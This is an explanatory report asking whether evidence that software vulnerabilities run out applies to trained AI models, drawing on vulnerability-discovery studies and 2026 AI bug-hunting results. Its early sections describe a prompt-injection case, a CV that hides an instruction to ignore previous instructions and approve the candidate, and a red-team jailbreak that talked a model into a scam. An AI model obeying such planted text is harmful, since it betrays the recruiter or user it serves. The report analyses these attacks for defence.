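# Do lessons about software bugs running out apply to the failures of trained AI models?

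## Why compare the failures of AI models with bugs in software?

Software developers have spent decades finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to make software do what its owner forbids, such as giving a stranger the contents of a customer database. Developers usually fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the program's code that they send to everyone who runs it. Security specialists have long disagreed about whether patching uses up the vulnerabilities or whether new ones turn up as fast as the old ones are fixed. Companies that build AI models now do similar work when they look for bad behaviour in a model, try to train it away, and release a new version. The software record is an obvious place to look for a forecast of where that work will lead.

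A program follows instructions that people wrote. To make a trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, developers instead choose a mathematical structure and collect a very large body of text. A training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers in the structure, called weights, until the model's output resembles the text. Together, the weights produce all the model's behaviour. Given some text, the model uses them to calculate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats. Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning produces much of chatbots' politeness and most of their refusals.

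A failure is any output or action that a model's developer meant to rule out. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks can be simple. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products before anyone else does, got a model to take part in a scam by first assuring it that no user would be harmed (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

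Repairs to programs and repairs to models can look superficially alike. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares one of each. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can read or alter the records. The repair is to use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

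The model failure in the comparison occurs in a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score each CV. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. Developers can train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make the trick less likely to work, but in David C's view none of them rules it out, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next token from a single run of text, and an attacker can always find another wording.

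### The argument from software

Anyone who forecasts the future of models from the history of software is arguing by analogy. In the standard form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out, a source resembles a target in certain known ways, the source has some further feature, and so the target probably has that feature or one like it. With software as the source and models as the target, the argument runs:

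1. Developers have found and fixed software vulnerabilities for decades, and over that time the supply of remaining ones took a certain course.
2. Trained models resemble software in the respects that determined that course.
3. Therefore, as developers find and fix the failures of models, the supply of remaining failures will take a similar course.

The conclusion can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which software findings go into the first premise. A system's pool is all the flaws present in it at a given time, found or not. Depletion is a lasting fall in the pool because developers remove flaws faster than new ones arrive. The depletion evidence is the software findings that suggest fixing flaws makes the remaining ones scarcer. The persistence evidence is the findings that suggest people keep finding flaws at much the same rate however many developers fix.

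One announcement can support both hope and doubt about finding every software bug. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's engineers had found them with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. Yet those 271 flaws were in a browser that specialists had spent years making secure, and Mozilla acknowledges that the industry had until then "largely fought security to a draw".

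Mozilla explains its optimism by saying that people designed Firefox in modules so that others could reason about whether each part was correct, and that its engineers had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla also warns that code written with AI, along with its bugs, might become too complex for people to understand. This argument is about software designed for people to understand. Nobody arranged a model's weights for people to read, so applying the argument to a chatbot requires some reason to think that readability does not matter or that something else makes up for its absence.

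### How a difference counts

Most objections to the analogy point to a difference between models and software. Such differences are easy to list, but a long list settles little, because some differences are irrelevant to the conclusion, just as some similarities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an irrelevant similarity from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, yet nobody should infer from flocks of white swans that congruent lines gather in groups. Mary Hesse, another philosopher discussed in the entry, required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source.

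For the present argument, what matters is whatever makes a pool shrink. The bookkeeping is simple:

pool next year = pool this year − flaws removed + flaws added

New code, new versions and faulty repairs add flaws, a process this report calls replenishment. Depletion requires removals to exceed replenishment for years, and the initial pool of flaws must be small enough for the removals to shrink it noticeably.

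If repairing a model created new failures far more often than patching a program does, evidence that software bugs run out would no longer apply to models, because it comes from programs where repairs introduce fewer new flaws. Evidence that bugs persist would apply more strongly, since flaws that persist despite cleaner repairs should also persist when repairs add more of them. If instead one round of fine-tuning removed many undiscovered failures, a model's failures should run out faster than bugs that developers fix one at a time, and evidence that bugs persist in software would apply less to models. Many large models run on graphics chips and most programs on ordinary processors, but this difference is irrelevant here because it doesn't affect how failures are removed or added.

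A single difference between software and models can also both remove failures and add them. Fine-tuning, for example, might fix failures nobody has found but break good behaviour elsewhere. The net effect then depends on how many failures it fixes and how many it adds, and an analogy can't establish either number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that give a conclusion some degree of probability from arguments that only show it deserves to be taken seriously. The software argument is probably the second kind. It offers a starting guess about models, which direct measurements should override.

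### Who has stated the differences

In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022), at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked how the customs for reporting software vulnerabilities would have to change for machine learning. They wrote that in many software cases a programmer can correct the mistake with a "relatively simple and localized change to the code". They gave an early and careful list of four ways in which machine-learning systems tend to differ.

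AI models are harder to patch than software. Attackers can fool an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, by adding faint patterns of noise. In one competition to defend against this, the winning entry lowered accuracy from 79 to 62 percent and needed extra training on more than a billion images. The same kinds of alteration still worked more than half the time.

Many systems are also inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of a flaw but cannot or will not fix it. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Improving security against one attack can also worsen security against another. For example, a defence that stops people from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to get a system to detect one that is not there. Vendors have since acknowledged the general problem. *Abuse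 Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes OpenAI's reason for excluding model security issues from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws: they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The other two differences in the CSET list are that some systems adapt to each user and that demonstration attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle. A phone's face recognition adjusts to its owner, for example, so one person's copy may have a vulnerability that another's lacks. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher.

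By the bookkeeping above, the trouble with patching and the vendors' inability to fix known flaws both count against the depletion evidence, since partial repairs remove fewer flaws and the repair in the tank example adds to them. Because models adapt to users, one repair may no longer work for everyone. The brittleness of attacks has no bearing on depletion, because it affects how much harm a flaw does, not how many flaws are left. It is also outdated as a description of language models, since Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* judges the cost of jailbreaking most models to be low.

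Lohn and Hoffman acknowledged that each difference they described has exceptions, and mentioned Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors whose fixes came slowly and made machines slower. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) gave such cases more weight in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They agreed that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, whereas small code changes often fix software ones. But they pointed out that the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to route internet traffic to one another, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace, and that security teams have learned to manage it with partial patches and layers of defence. If they are right, the best guide to AI models may be the computer security problems that are hardest to fix, and average software may be a poor one.

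David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software*, a 2024 essay for general readers, puts the contrast in more basic terms. It describes software as understandable instructions that people write and then check piece by piece against cases they specified in advance. A model is trained on data, and its output depends on numbers that no human chose or even saw. When a model fails, developers fine-tune it or reword its prompts, and rarely go back to the training data and algorithm, which are the closest thing it has to source code.

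Readers objected that a model's weights are data and that it still takes software to run them, and one noted that engineers can surround a model with ordinary code that restricts what it does. Another, gjm, put it better by saying that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. Manheim accepted this comparison in *Technologies and Terminology*, a follow-up written with help from Abram Demski, and admitted misstating the case. The label hardly matters to the question of whether failures run out, because a model could count as software by any definition and still respond to repair in a way that no browser does.

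Boyd Kane's *Beliefs that are true for regular software*, from October 2025, lists five beliefs that hold for ordinary programs but mislead people about AI models. It is the list closest to the dispute about whether failures run out. One remark Kane set out to correct was that AIs will get more reliable over time, which is the hopeful version of the analogy with software bugs.

| True of ordinary software | Kane's account of AI models | Bearing on the pool |
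|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code | Bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of the training data | There is no single mistake to remove |
| Careful reading of the code can locate a bug | Nobody can work back from the behaviour to the data behind it | Removal involves guesswork |
| A bug does not return after a fix | Retraining shows only that the behaviour is gone for the prompts developers tried | Developers may count a failure as removed while it remains |
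| The same input gives the same result | Trivial changes of wording can change the answer, and companies add some variation on purpose | One successful test proves little about similar inputs |
| Developers can build to a specification | Developers cannot guarantee general conduct, such as never advising a crime | Nobody can certify that the pool is empty |

This is partly because the datasets are so large. Kane calculates that one person would need more than 85,000 years to read FineWeb, a popular training dataset of about 11 trillion words.

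All five contrasts favour the persistence evidence, though Kane states some of them too absolutely. Developers sometimes find the cause of a behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, a 2026 account of a harmless failure, traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to one part of training. While preparing an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given high rewards (the scores that training pushes a model to raise) to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit spread from there. OpenAI then removed that reward for future models and filtered the training data. By then the habit had run through several generations of models, and removing the reward did not change the weights of those already finished. Kane's list is also one-sided by design, with no differences that might favour models, and a fair comparison has to look for those too.

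People who have compared the two cases hold four main positions. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a Microsoft team argues that the analogy holds. It expects safer design and layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory flaw common in programs of the early 2000s. David C and Kane argue that models are worse off than software because developers cannot fix the underlying cause of their failures. A third position is that models are better off because training generalises. For example, Microsoft's red team found that safety training in English alone also worked in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Finally, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety does not depend on the model alone. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, so only something outside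 the model, such as a mail scanner, can catch the malicious link.

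## Do software flaws run out as they are found and fixed?

Whether flaws run out depends partly on how fast people find them, which the earlier bookkeeping left out. If developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, the pool follows a simple rule:

change in pool per year = new flaws per year − discovery rate × pool

The discovery rate measures how quickly people find any given flaw. At a rate of 0.5 a year, people find flaws at a pace of 500 a year when 1,000 remain and 50 a year when 100 remain, so findings slow down as fewer flaws are left.

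Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws and programmers add none. At a discovery rate of 0.5 per year, 607 flaws remain after one year and 82 after five. The number of flaws decays exponentially, halving about every 17 months, until eventually none are left.

Now suppose programmers also add 100 flaws a year. The pool shrinks only until people find flaws as fast as programmers add them. That happens at 200 flaws, because 0.5 × 200 = 100, and the pool stays at that size however long the search continues. A discovery rate ten times higher lowers it to 20. Better searching therefore makes the program safer without emptying the pool. The yearly number of fixes doesn't measure this improvement, because once the pool has settled, developers fix 100 flaws a year at either discovery rate.

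*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses the same rule but adds a term for flaws that disappear before anyone finds them, for example because programmers delete or redesign the code around them. Older mathematical models mostly assumed a fixed pool of flaws. That assumption suits a program that stays the same, but many companies now change their software continuously. In that case, Faghani expects a better search to cause a temporary surge in discoveries as people find the old flaws, followed by a lasting minimum rate set by the arrival of new ones.

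### Why the last flaws take so long

The rule above treats all flaws as equally easy to find, but some crash a program every day and others appear only with a combination of inputs that nobody has tried in 20 years. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) works out how this difference affects a program under test.

If a tester runs random tests and fixes whatever fails, a flaw that makes a fraction E of all possible tests fail has about an e^(−Et) chance of surviving t tests. It therefore contributes about E × e^(−Et) to the chance that the next test fails. Flaws with a large E are soon fixed, and flaws with a tiny E almost never show up, so most of what the tester finds at any moment comes from flaws with E near 1/t. These are the flaws that would be expected to turn up about once in the testing done so far. As testing continues, the tester finds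 rarer and rarer flaws.

Brady and colleagues showed that in a large program these separate exponential curves add up to a much flatter one, with the failure rate of the whole program falling roughly as k/t, where k is a constant. This is easiest to see when the flaws are spread evenly across the scale of difficulty, with as many between one in ten and one in a hundred as between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The density of flaws at each E is then k/E, and the failure rate is the integral of E × (k/E) × e^(−Et), which is k/t.

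Two hypothetical programs each have 50 flaws. In the first, every flaw turns up on average once in 10 days of testing. In the second, ten of the flaws each turn up on average once a day, ten once in 10 days, ten once in 100, ten once in 1,000 and ten once in 10,000.

| Days of testing | Identical flaws: failures per day | Identical flaws left | Unequal flaws: failures per day | Unequal flaws left |
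|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.47 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.047 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0046 | 13 |

After 100 days, the program with identical flaws has no flaws left. In the program with unequal flaws, each tenfold increase in testing cuts the failure rate to about a tenth but removes only ten more flaws. That program keeps getting more reliable for its users, even though plenty of flaws remain for an attacker to find.

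Engineers had already seen this slow decline in practice before Brady and colleagues set out to explain it. Adams had measured it in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and safety engineers had a rule of thumb that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours without failing. The proof assumes that the same kind of testing continues throughout. Real testers concentrate on the parts of the program they know, so t in k/t counts only the time spent testing the parts they cover. In the experience of Brady and colleagues, a debugging team improves a program quickly, reaches the point of diminishing returns, and hands it to another tester, who soon finds several important bugs.

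Ross Anderson, one of the three, later argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. The k/t result makes this plausible. If a company publishes its source code and every flaw becomes ten times easier to find, each of the defenders' tests is as effective as ten were before, so the same amount of testing leaves the program with a tenth of the failure rate. Each of an attacker's attempts also becomes ten times as effective, which cancels the defenders' gain.

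The k/t result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about depletion. Failures do become rarer as more effort goes into finding and fixing flaws, which is evidence for depletion. But the number of flaws left falls only with the logarithm of that effort, so a program can become steadily more reliable while most of its obscure flaws remain.

### Two studies of ageing software

By the early 2000s, researchers had enough public records to check whether the number of undiscovered flaws in real software was shrinking. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), checked this using ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. The answer mattered because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it before many users have installed the patch. That harm is worth accepting only if the search leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find.

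If the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities were shrinking, the rate of discovery should have fallen over time. To check, Rescorla followed four products from their release (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), with between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in any program, from 1997 to 2000, and looked at how old they were when someone found them. None of the four products showed a clear decline, and among the yearly groups only 1999 did.

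Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This does not show that the rate was constant, because the data were too sparse to rule out much else. For FreeBSD, the margin of error on the fitted exponential curve was so large that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities might have been halving every few months or every four years. Combining all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities gave a firmer result, a half-life of about 2.5 years. But Rescorla treated this as a best-case estimate of how fast vulnerabilities run out, because programs released late in the period had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Severe vulnerabilities ran out no faster than the rest.

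Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, thought the data were the problem. ICAT often gave the wrong starting date for a flaw, because people who report one tend to check only recent versions. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), he therefore used OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public history of every change to the code. With that history, he could trace each vulnerability back to the day someone wrote it. Thirty-nine of the vulnerabilities found over 30 months were already present in version 2.2. Two statistical models fitted the record, with estimates of about 4 and about 11 vulnerabilities still undiscovered.

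That estimate was too optimistic. Ozment and a colleague soon repeated the analysis on more data and found that depletion had begun later, and was slower, than Ozment first calculated. The 2005 paper now has a note at the top directing readers to use the newer results instead.

The newer study, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006), is still the best-known evidence that software flaws run out. It followed OpenBSD for 7.5 years and fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and separated the vulnerabilities already in the code at the start from those that arrived with later changes. Later changes could not replenish the original group, so it could be checked for depletion on its own. There was plenty of old code to study, since at least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

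Of the 140 vulnerabilities that people reported, 87 were in the old code. Reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. Half of the old vulnerabilities that were reported took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer, because the count leaves out flaws that nobody had found by 2005. The total of 87 was also far above the earlier forecast. One of Ozment's two models had estimated that version 2.2 contained 43 vulnerabilities, or 57 at most. The newer study drew on more databases, which may account for some of the gap, but the old code clearly still had many undiscovered flaws in 2000, when few seemed to be left.

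Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of the decline. Exponential models did not fit, and only a logarithmic model devised by the reliability engineer John Musa passed their tests. In Musa's model, the rate of findings eventually falls as 1/t, as Brady and colleagues would have predicted. Ozment and Schechter used it to estimate that the daily rate of reports had dropped by about half, from 0.051 to 0.024, and that people had found 67.6 percent of the old vulnerabilities. The percentage is less reliable than the falling rate, because a logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but never levels off at a total.

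A slow decline of this kind also makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Under a 1/t law, the rate of findings halves between the second and fourth years of a search, and halves again by the eighth. In a product with 39 or even 111 known vulnerabilities, such a gradual decline is hard to distinguish from no decline. The studies also examined different systems. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard at security, reasoning that if depletion did not appear there, it was unlikely to appear anywhere. Their result shows that depletion can happen, but is little evidence of how common it is.

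The same records also show that newer code brought new vulnerabilities. Over the first seven of the study's fifteen half-year periods, people reported 55 vulnerabilities in old code and 18 in newer code. Over the last seven, they reported 29 and 31. Reports from the old code fell by nearly half, but the total fell by only 18 percent, from 73 to 60. Part of the rise in newer code was inevitable, since that code started from nothing and accumulated, but an OpenBSD user would still have experienced only the smaller overall decline.

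Neither study could measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, because vulnerability reports don't record the hours spent searching. A falling count may mean that flaws are scarcer or that people have lost interest in looking for them. The count can also stay steady while flaws become scarcer, if more people look each year. Rescorla acknowledged this problem, as did Ozment and Schechter, but neither study had a way to correct for it.

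Ozment did find one clue to the number of flaws that does not depend on trends. If the supply were practically unlimited and people found flaws at random, two researchers would almost never find the same one. Yet two or three people independently found at least 14 (nearly 8 percent) of the 182 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited a finder. They did so while Microsoft was still preparing the patch, which usually took a few months. This is evidence against an unlimited supply, but only of the flaws people were likely to find anyway. Researchers use similar tools, look in the same popular places and chase the same newly fashionable kinds of bug, so they could keep finding the same flaws even if a great many others remained.

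### The surge of 2026

Language models have since sped up the search. Firefox developers fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The monthly average for 2025 was 21.5. Mozilla's engineers had found 271 of the 423 with Claude Mythos Preview, and 180 of those were serious enough that an attacker could succeed just by getting a user to visit a malicious web page. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes two Firefox releases earlier. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only a few months before that, open-source developers mostly considered AI-written bug reports a nuisance.

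Mozilla also gives reasons, beyond these numbers, for its claim that the defects are finite. It says that until recently, automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with random or malformed input, covered some parts of the browser well and others badly. Skilled people could find what the tools missed by reading the code, but they were few and the work was slow. This favored attackers, who could spend months looking for a single bug. A model that reads code as well as the best researchers makes all such bugs easy to find. Mozilla expects no further layer of bugs behind these because the browser has a modular design.

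In terms of the pool, this claim means that the discovery rate has jumped for all flaws at once, including the obscure ones that make the last stretch so slow. If true, that would break the 1/t pattern. The claim that flaws are finite supports the argument much less. Whether it holds depends partly on how one counts flaws, since on some definitions a program can have infinitely many, and even a finite pool never empties if programmers keep adding flaws. Mozilla's largest concession is its footnote about AI-written code, because code that people cannot follow could gain new flaws faster and make each one harder to find. Both changes would raise the number of flaws at which the pool settles.

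The surge extends well beyond one browser. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined ten years of CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. The catalogue gained 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and the monthly count was still rising in October 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so the true share is unknown.

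The age of the flaws is more direct evidence about whether they are running out. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in reports, but old bugs also became a larger share of the total. That share should have fallen if old code had few bugs left to find, so Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date. They could date most of the records for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but only 2 to 3 percent of the other records, so the finding covers a small and perhaps unusual part of the world's software.

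In October 2026 the security company Calif published an account of how to exploit a 37-year-old bug in the OpenBSD kernel. The bug is older than OpenBSD, which split off from another system in the 1990s, so it had remained through the developers' famous audit and all 7.5 years of the study. One bug does not overturn a decline measured over 87 bugs, and a long tail of obscure flaws is consistent with a logarithmic curve, but this bug's age suggests how long that tail may be.

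### Why a surge proves neither side

The number of flaws people find in a year is the discovery rate multiplied by the pool of undiscovered flaws. A surge can come from a rise in either, and the discovery rate clearly rose in 2026. We can't tell from the surge how large the pool was to begin with.

Two hypothetical programs each gain 100 new flaws a year and have settled at 100 findings a year, about 8 a month. One has a pool of 200 undiscovered flaws and a discovery rate of 0.5 a year. The other has a pool of 200,000 and a rate of 0.0005. If a new tool makes the search ten times faster for both, developers of the small-pool program learn of about 70 flaws in the first month, and developers of the large-pool program learn of about 83. Both teams see a surge in findings, and neither can tell from it whether its pool is small or large. By the twelfth month, the small pool has dropped to about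 21 flaws and yields 9 findings a month, while the large pool still holds more than 199,000 and yields about 83.

So the useful evidence comes after the surge, and only if the tool and the effort stay the same. Both have changed in 2026. New models appear every few months, and each improvement starts a new surge before anyone has seen how the last one ends. More people are also using the models. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in the 2026 records, up from 3,987 a year earlier.

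Even if a search stops finding bugs, the software may still contain some that the search method can't find, and it is easy to conclude wrongly that none are left. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, repeats a comparison, credited from memory to the security researcher Halvar Flake, between looking for bugs and fishing in a murky lake, where nobody can see how many fish there are. If the catch dries up, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a different rod, a net, or a machine that hunts fish underwater.

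Some flaws may be undetectable by any method that looks only at code. Saxe imagines a hospital database that only doctors with US citizenship may search, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If nobody wrote the rule into the program, the code contains nothing wrong, and a tool would need information about what the hospital intended. Even a very capable model that reads only code will discover such flaws at a rate close to zero, so they will remain after the other flaws are gone.

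A group at Arizona State University came close to running the fishing experiment. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor there, described it in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The group had heard that Claude Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and tested how many older GPT models could find. The models found about 300 at first, and about 600 after the researchers organised the models' work in the way they believed Mythos did. When the researchers also trained them on the characteristics of known vulnerabilities, the models found about 1,000.

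The kernel had not become three times as buggy, so anyone who had stopped at 300 because few new flaws were turning up would have badly underestimated how many there were. The figures are round ones from a talk, and the group was finding flaws faster than it could write them up, so the Linux developers may still reject some. Even so, if better technique alone doubles or triples the number of flaws found, they were probably not close to running out. Convincing evidence of depletion would be a much better method searching the same code and finding almost nothing new. Nobody has yet reported that for a large program.

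Tony Anscombe, who reported on the same talk for WeLiveSecurity, offers a hopeful reading of it and suggests that the discovery of flaws may be approaching a peak. The world has a large but limited amount of old software, AI could work through all of it, and developers could check new programs with the same tools before release. Anscombe allows that this may be wishful thinking. The forecast is at least coherent, since it would follow from the pool equation if the discovery rate rose for every kind of flaw and new flaws arrived more slowly. Companies could slow the arrival of new flaws by checking their code before release, but the kernel results cast doubt on how soon the discovery rate will rise for every kind of flaw.

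### What depletion needs

Together, the equation and the evidence give four conditions under which a pool of flaws can run low. OpenBSD's old code met all four well enough for its flaws to decline slowly. The evidence of depletion carries over to trained models only if they meet these conditions too.

Developers must be able to remove flaws one at a time. In the equation, each finding takes one flaw out of the pool and leaves the rest unchanged. This fairly describes most of the 271 Firefox fixes, where a bug sits in particular lines of code and disappears when someone changes them. The equation also assumes that someone fixes each flaw that is found, but Lbath and colleagues found that outside developers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk. A known flaw that nobody repairs stays in the pool and becomes more dangerous if knowledge of it spreads.

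The repairs must also add few flaws of their own. One of the models that Ozment fitted to OpenBSD estimated 0.15 new flaws per fix. At that rate, the pool in the earlier example would settle at about 235 flaws instead of 200, which is only a minor problem. At one new flaw per fix, the pool would never shrink. Hasty repairs could push software towards that higher rate. Forrester's *Harness Up for Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) describes tests by the company 1Password in which more than half of AI-written patches left attackers a way in, created a new vulnerability, or did both.

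Flaws run out only if new ones are added slowly compared with the rate at which old ones are found and fixed. Brady and colleagues used nearly the same equation for harmful mutations in a living population, where natural selection removes them and new mutations replace them. The population always carries some defects, and the number depends on the balance between the two processes. The number of flaws in OpenBSD's old code could fall so clearly because no new ones were being added to it. Software that its owners rewrite every month keeps gaining many new flaws, so searching can at best hold the number at a low, steady level.

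Finally, searching for flaws must not change them. A browser bug stays the same whether or not a tester is looking for it, and fixing nearby bugs does not make it harder to find. The flaws that survive testing are obscure only because testers have removed the obvious ones. Ozment lists three assumptions of the standard statistical models: testing conditions match those in real use, the software stays the same apart from repairs, and time measures effort. The list does not include the assumption that searching leaves flaws unchanged. A few timing bugs do disappear when a programmer slows the program down to watch it, but people working on ordinary software have not had to worry about much else of this kind.

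## What counts as one flaw in a program, and in a model?

Flaws can run out only if they can be counted, and counting them requires a way to tell one flaw from another. In software, people usually count repairs. Suppose a fuzzer produces 5,000 damaged image files that crash a photo viewer. A developer finds that 4,990 of the crashes happen because the program uses the image width stated in the file without checking it. Adding one check stops all of those crashes. The other ten come from a mistake in the code that reads colours. The fuzzer has found 5,000 crashing inputs but only two flaws, each with its own root cause, which is the single defect whose removal stops a whole group of failures.

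The public catalogue of vulnerabilities works in much the same way. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that issue CVE numbers should give two vulnerabilities separate numbers if developers can fix each one independently. If a buffer overflow happens only after an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too big for the space reserved for it), the two share a number. Products that contain the same faulty code also share a number, but products with similar mistakes in separately written code each get their own. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this method to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

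The rule leaves room for judgement. Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that anyone asking whether one fix would stop two crashes must also decide whether edits to several lines are one fix or two. When the issuing organisations can't tell whether two problems need separate fixes, their convention is to give both a single number. Conventions like this might change a count of 90 flaws to 80 or 100, but nobody would use them to count the photo viewer's two flaws as 5,000. The decline in flaws found in OpenBSD's old code would probably still appear under a different convention.

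### Sparse or dense

In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), Bruce Schneier considered whether the US government should keep the vulnerabilities it discovers for its own attacks or have them fixed. He argued that the answer depends on how many there are. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix takes away something an attacker could have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing the American finds will hardly hinder the Chinese. Geer (2014) gave a numerical example in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, a mailing-list post that repeats part of a conference keynote. He wrote that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand has "no detectable value".

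Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy every one on the market, at ten times any rival bid, and publish them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Schneier therefore still favoured fixing most vulnerabilities, and especially valued tools and coding practices that eliminate whole classes of them. Such fixes make a large pool of vulnerabilities less discouraging, because they also remove flaws that nobody has found.

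Whether flaws look sparse or dense also depends on which flaws people count. Geer (2019) compared a starting estimate of 40 flaws of any kind per thousand lines of code with the 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines that the security company Veracode was finding. At those rates, a million-line program would have 40,000 flaws, 100 of them vulnerabilities.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed a third answer, that the flaws in one program can run out while the world's supply grows. On this view, people can clean up a project such as the Chrome browser because its vulnerabilities are sparse, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes so fast that new vulnerabilities keep arriving.

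### A program with infinitely many flaws

In April 2026, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claimed in *Vulnerability Abundance* to have settled the dispute with a proof. They wrote a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, and argued that it contains infinitely many distinct vulnerabilities.

The program starts with eleven functions, each with one classic vulnerability. It also contains a generator. On each run, the generator reads a counter n, writes a new module of code containing five more vulnerabilities, and raises the counter by one. The details vary with n. One of the five is a buffer of 16 + n bytes that the module fills without checking the length of the input, so an attack that works on module 7 needs changes before it works on module 42. After k runs, the total is:

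vulnerabilities = 11 + 5k

With enough runs, the total will exceed any limit. It takes 198 runs to pass 1,000, for example. The set of all the vulnerabilities the program could ever write is therefore infinite.

The arithmetic is correct, but the proof doesn't show that any fixed body of code contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. The number is finite at any given moment. Before the first run, the program has eleven working vulnerabilities and a generator that can write more. Each run adds code with five new ones, so after 100 runs there are 511. This is replenishment in the sense used earlier, and it continues only while someone keeps running the generator.

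Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipated the objection that their program has only eleven vulnerabilities. They replied that vulnerabilities lie in what a program does when it runs as well as in its source code, and that a program able to write and load new code contains whatever it will write. That use of "contains" is defensible, but someone deciding whether to keep patching needs to distinguish a flaw that exists from one that a program will create next year. They also say it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program, which is all that Mozilla's claim about Firefox requires.

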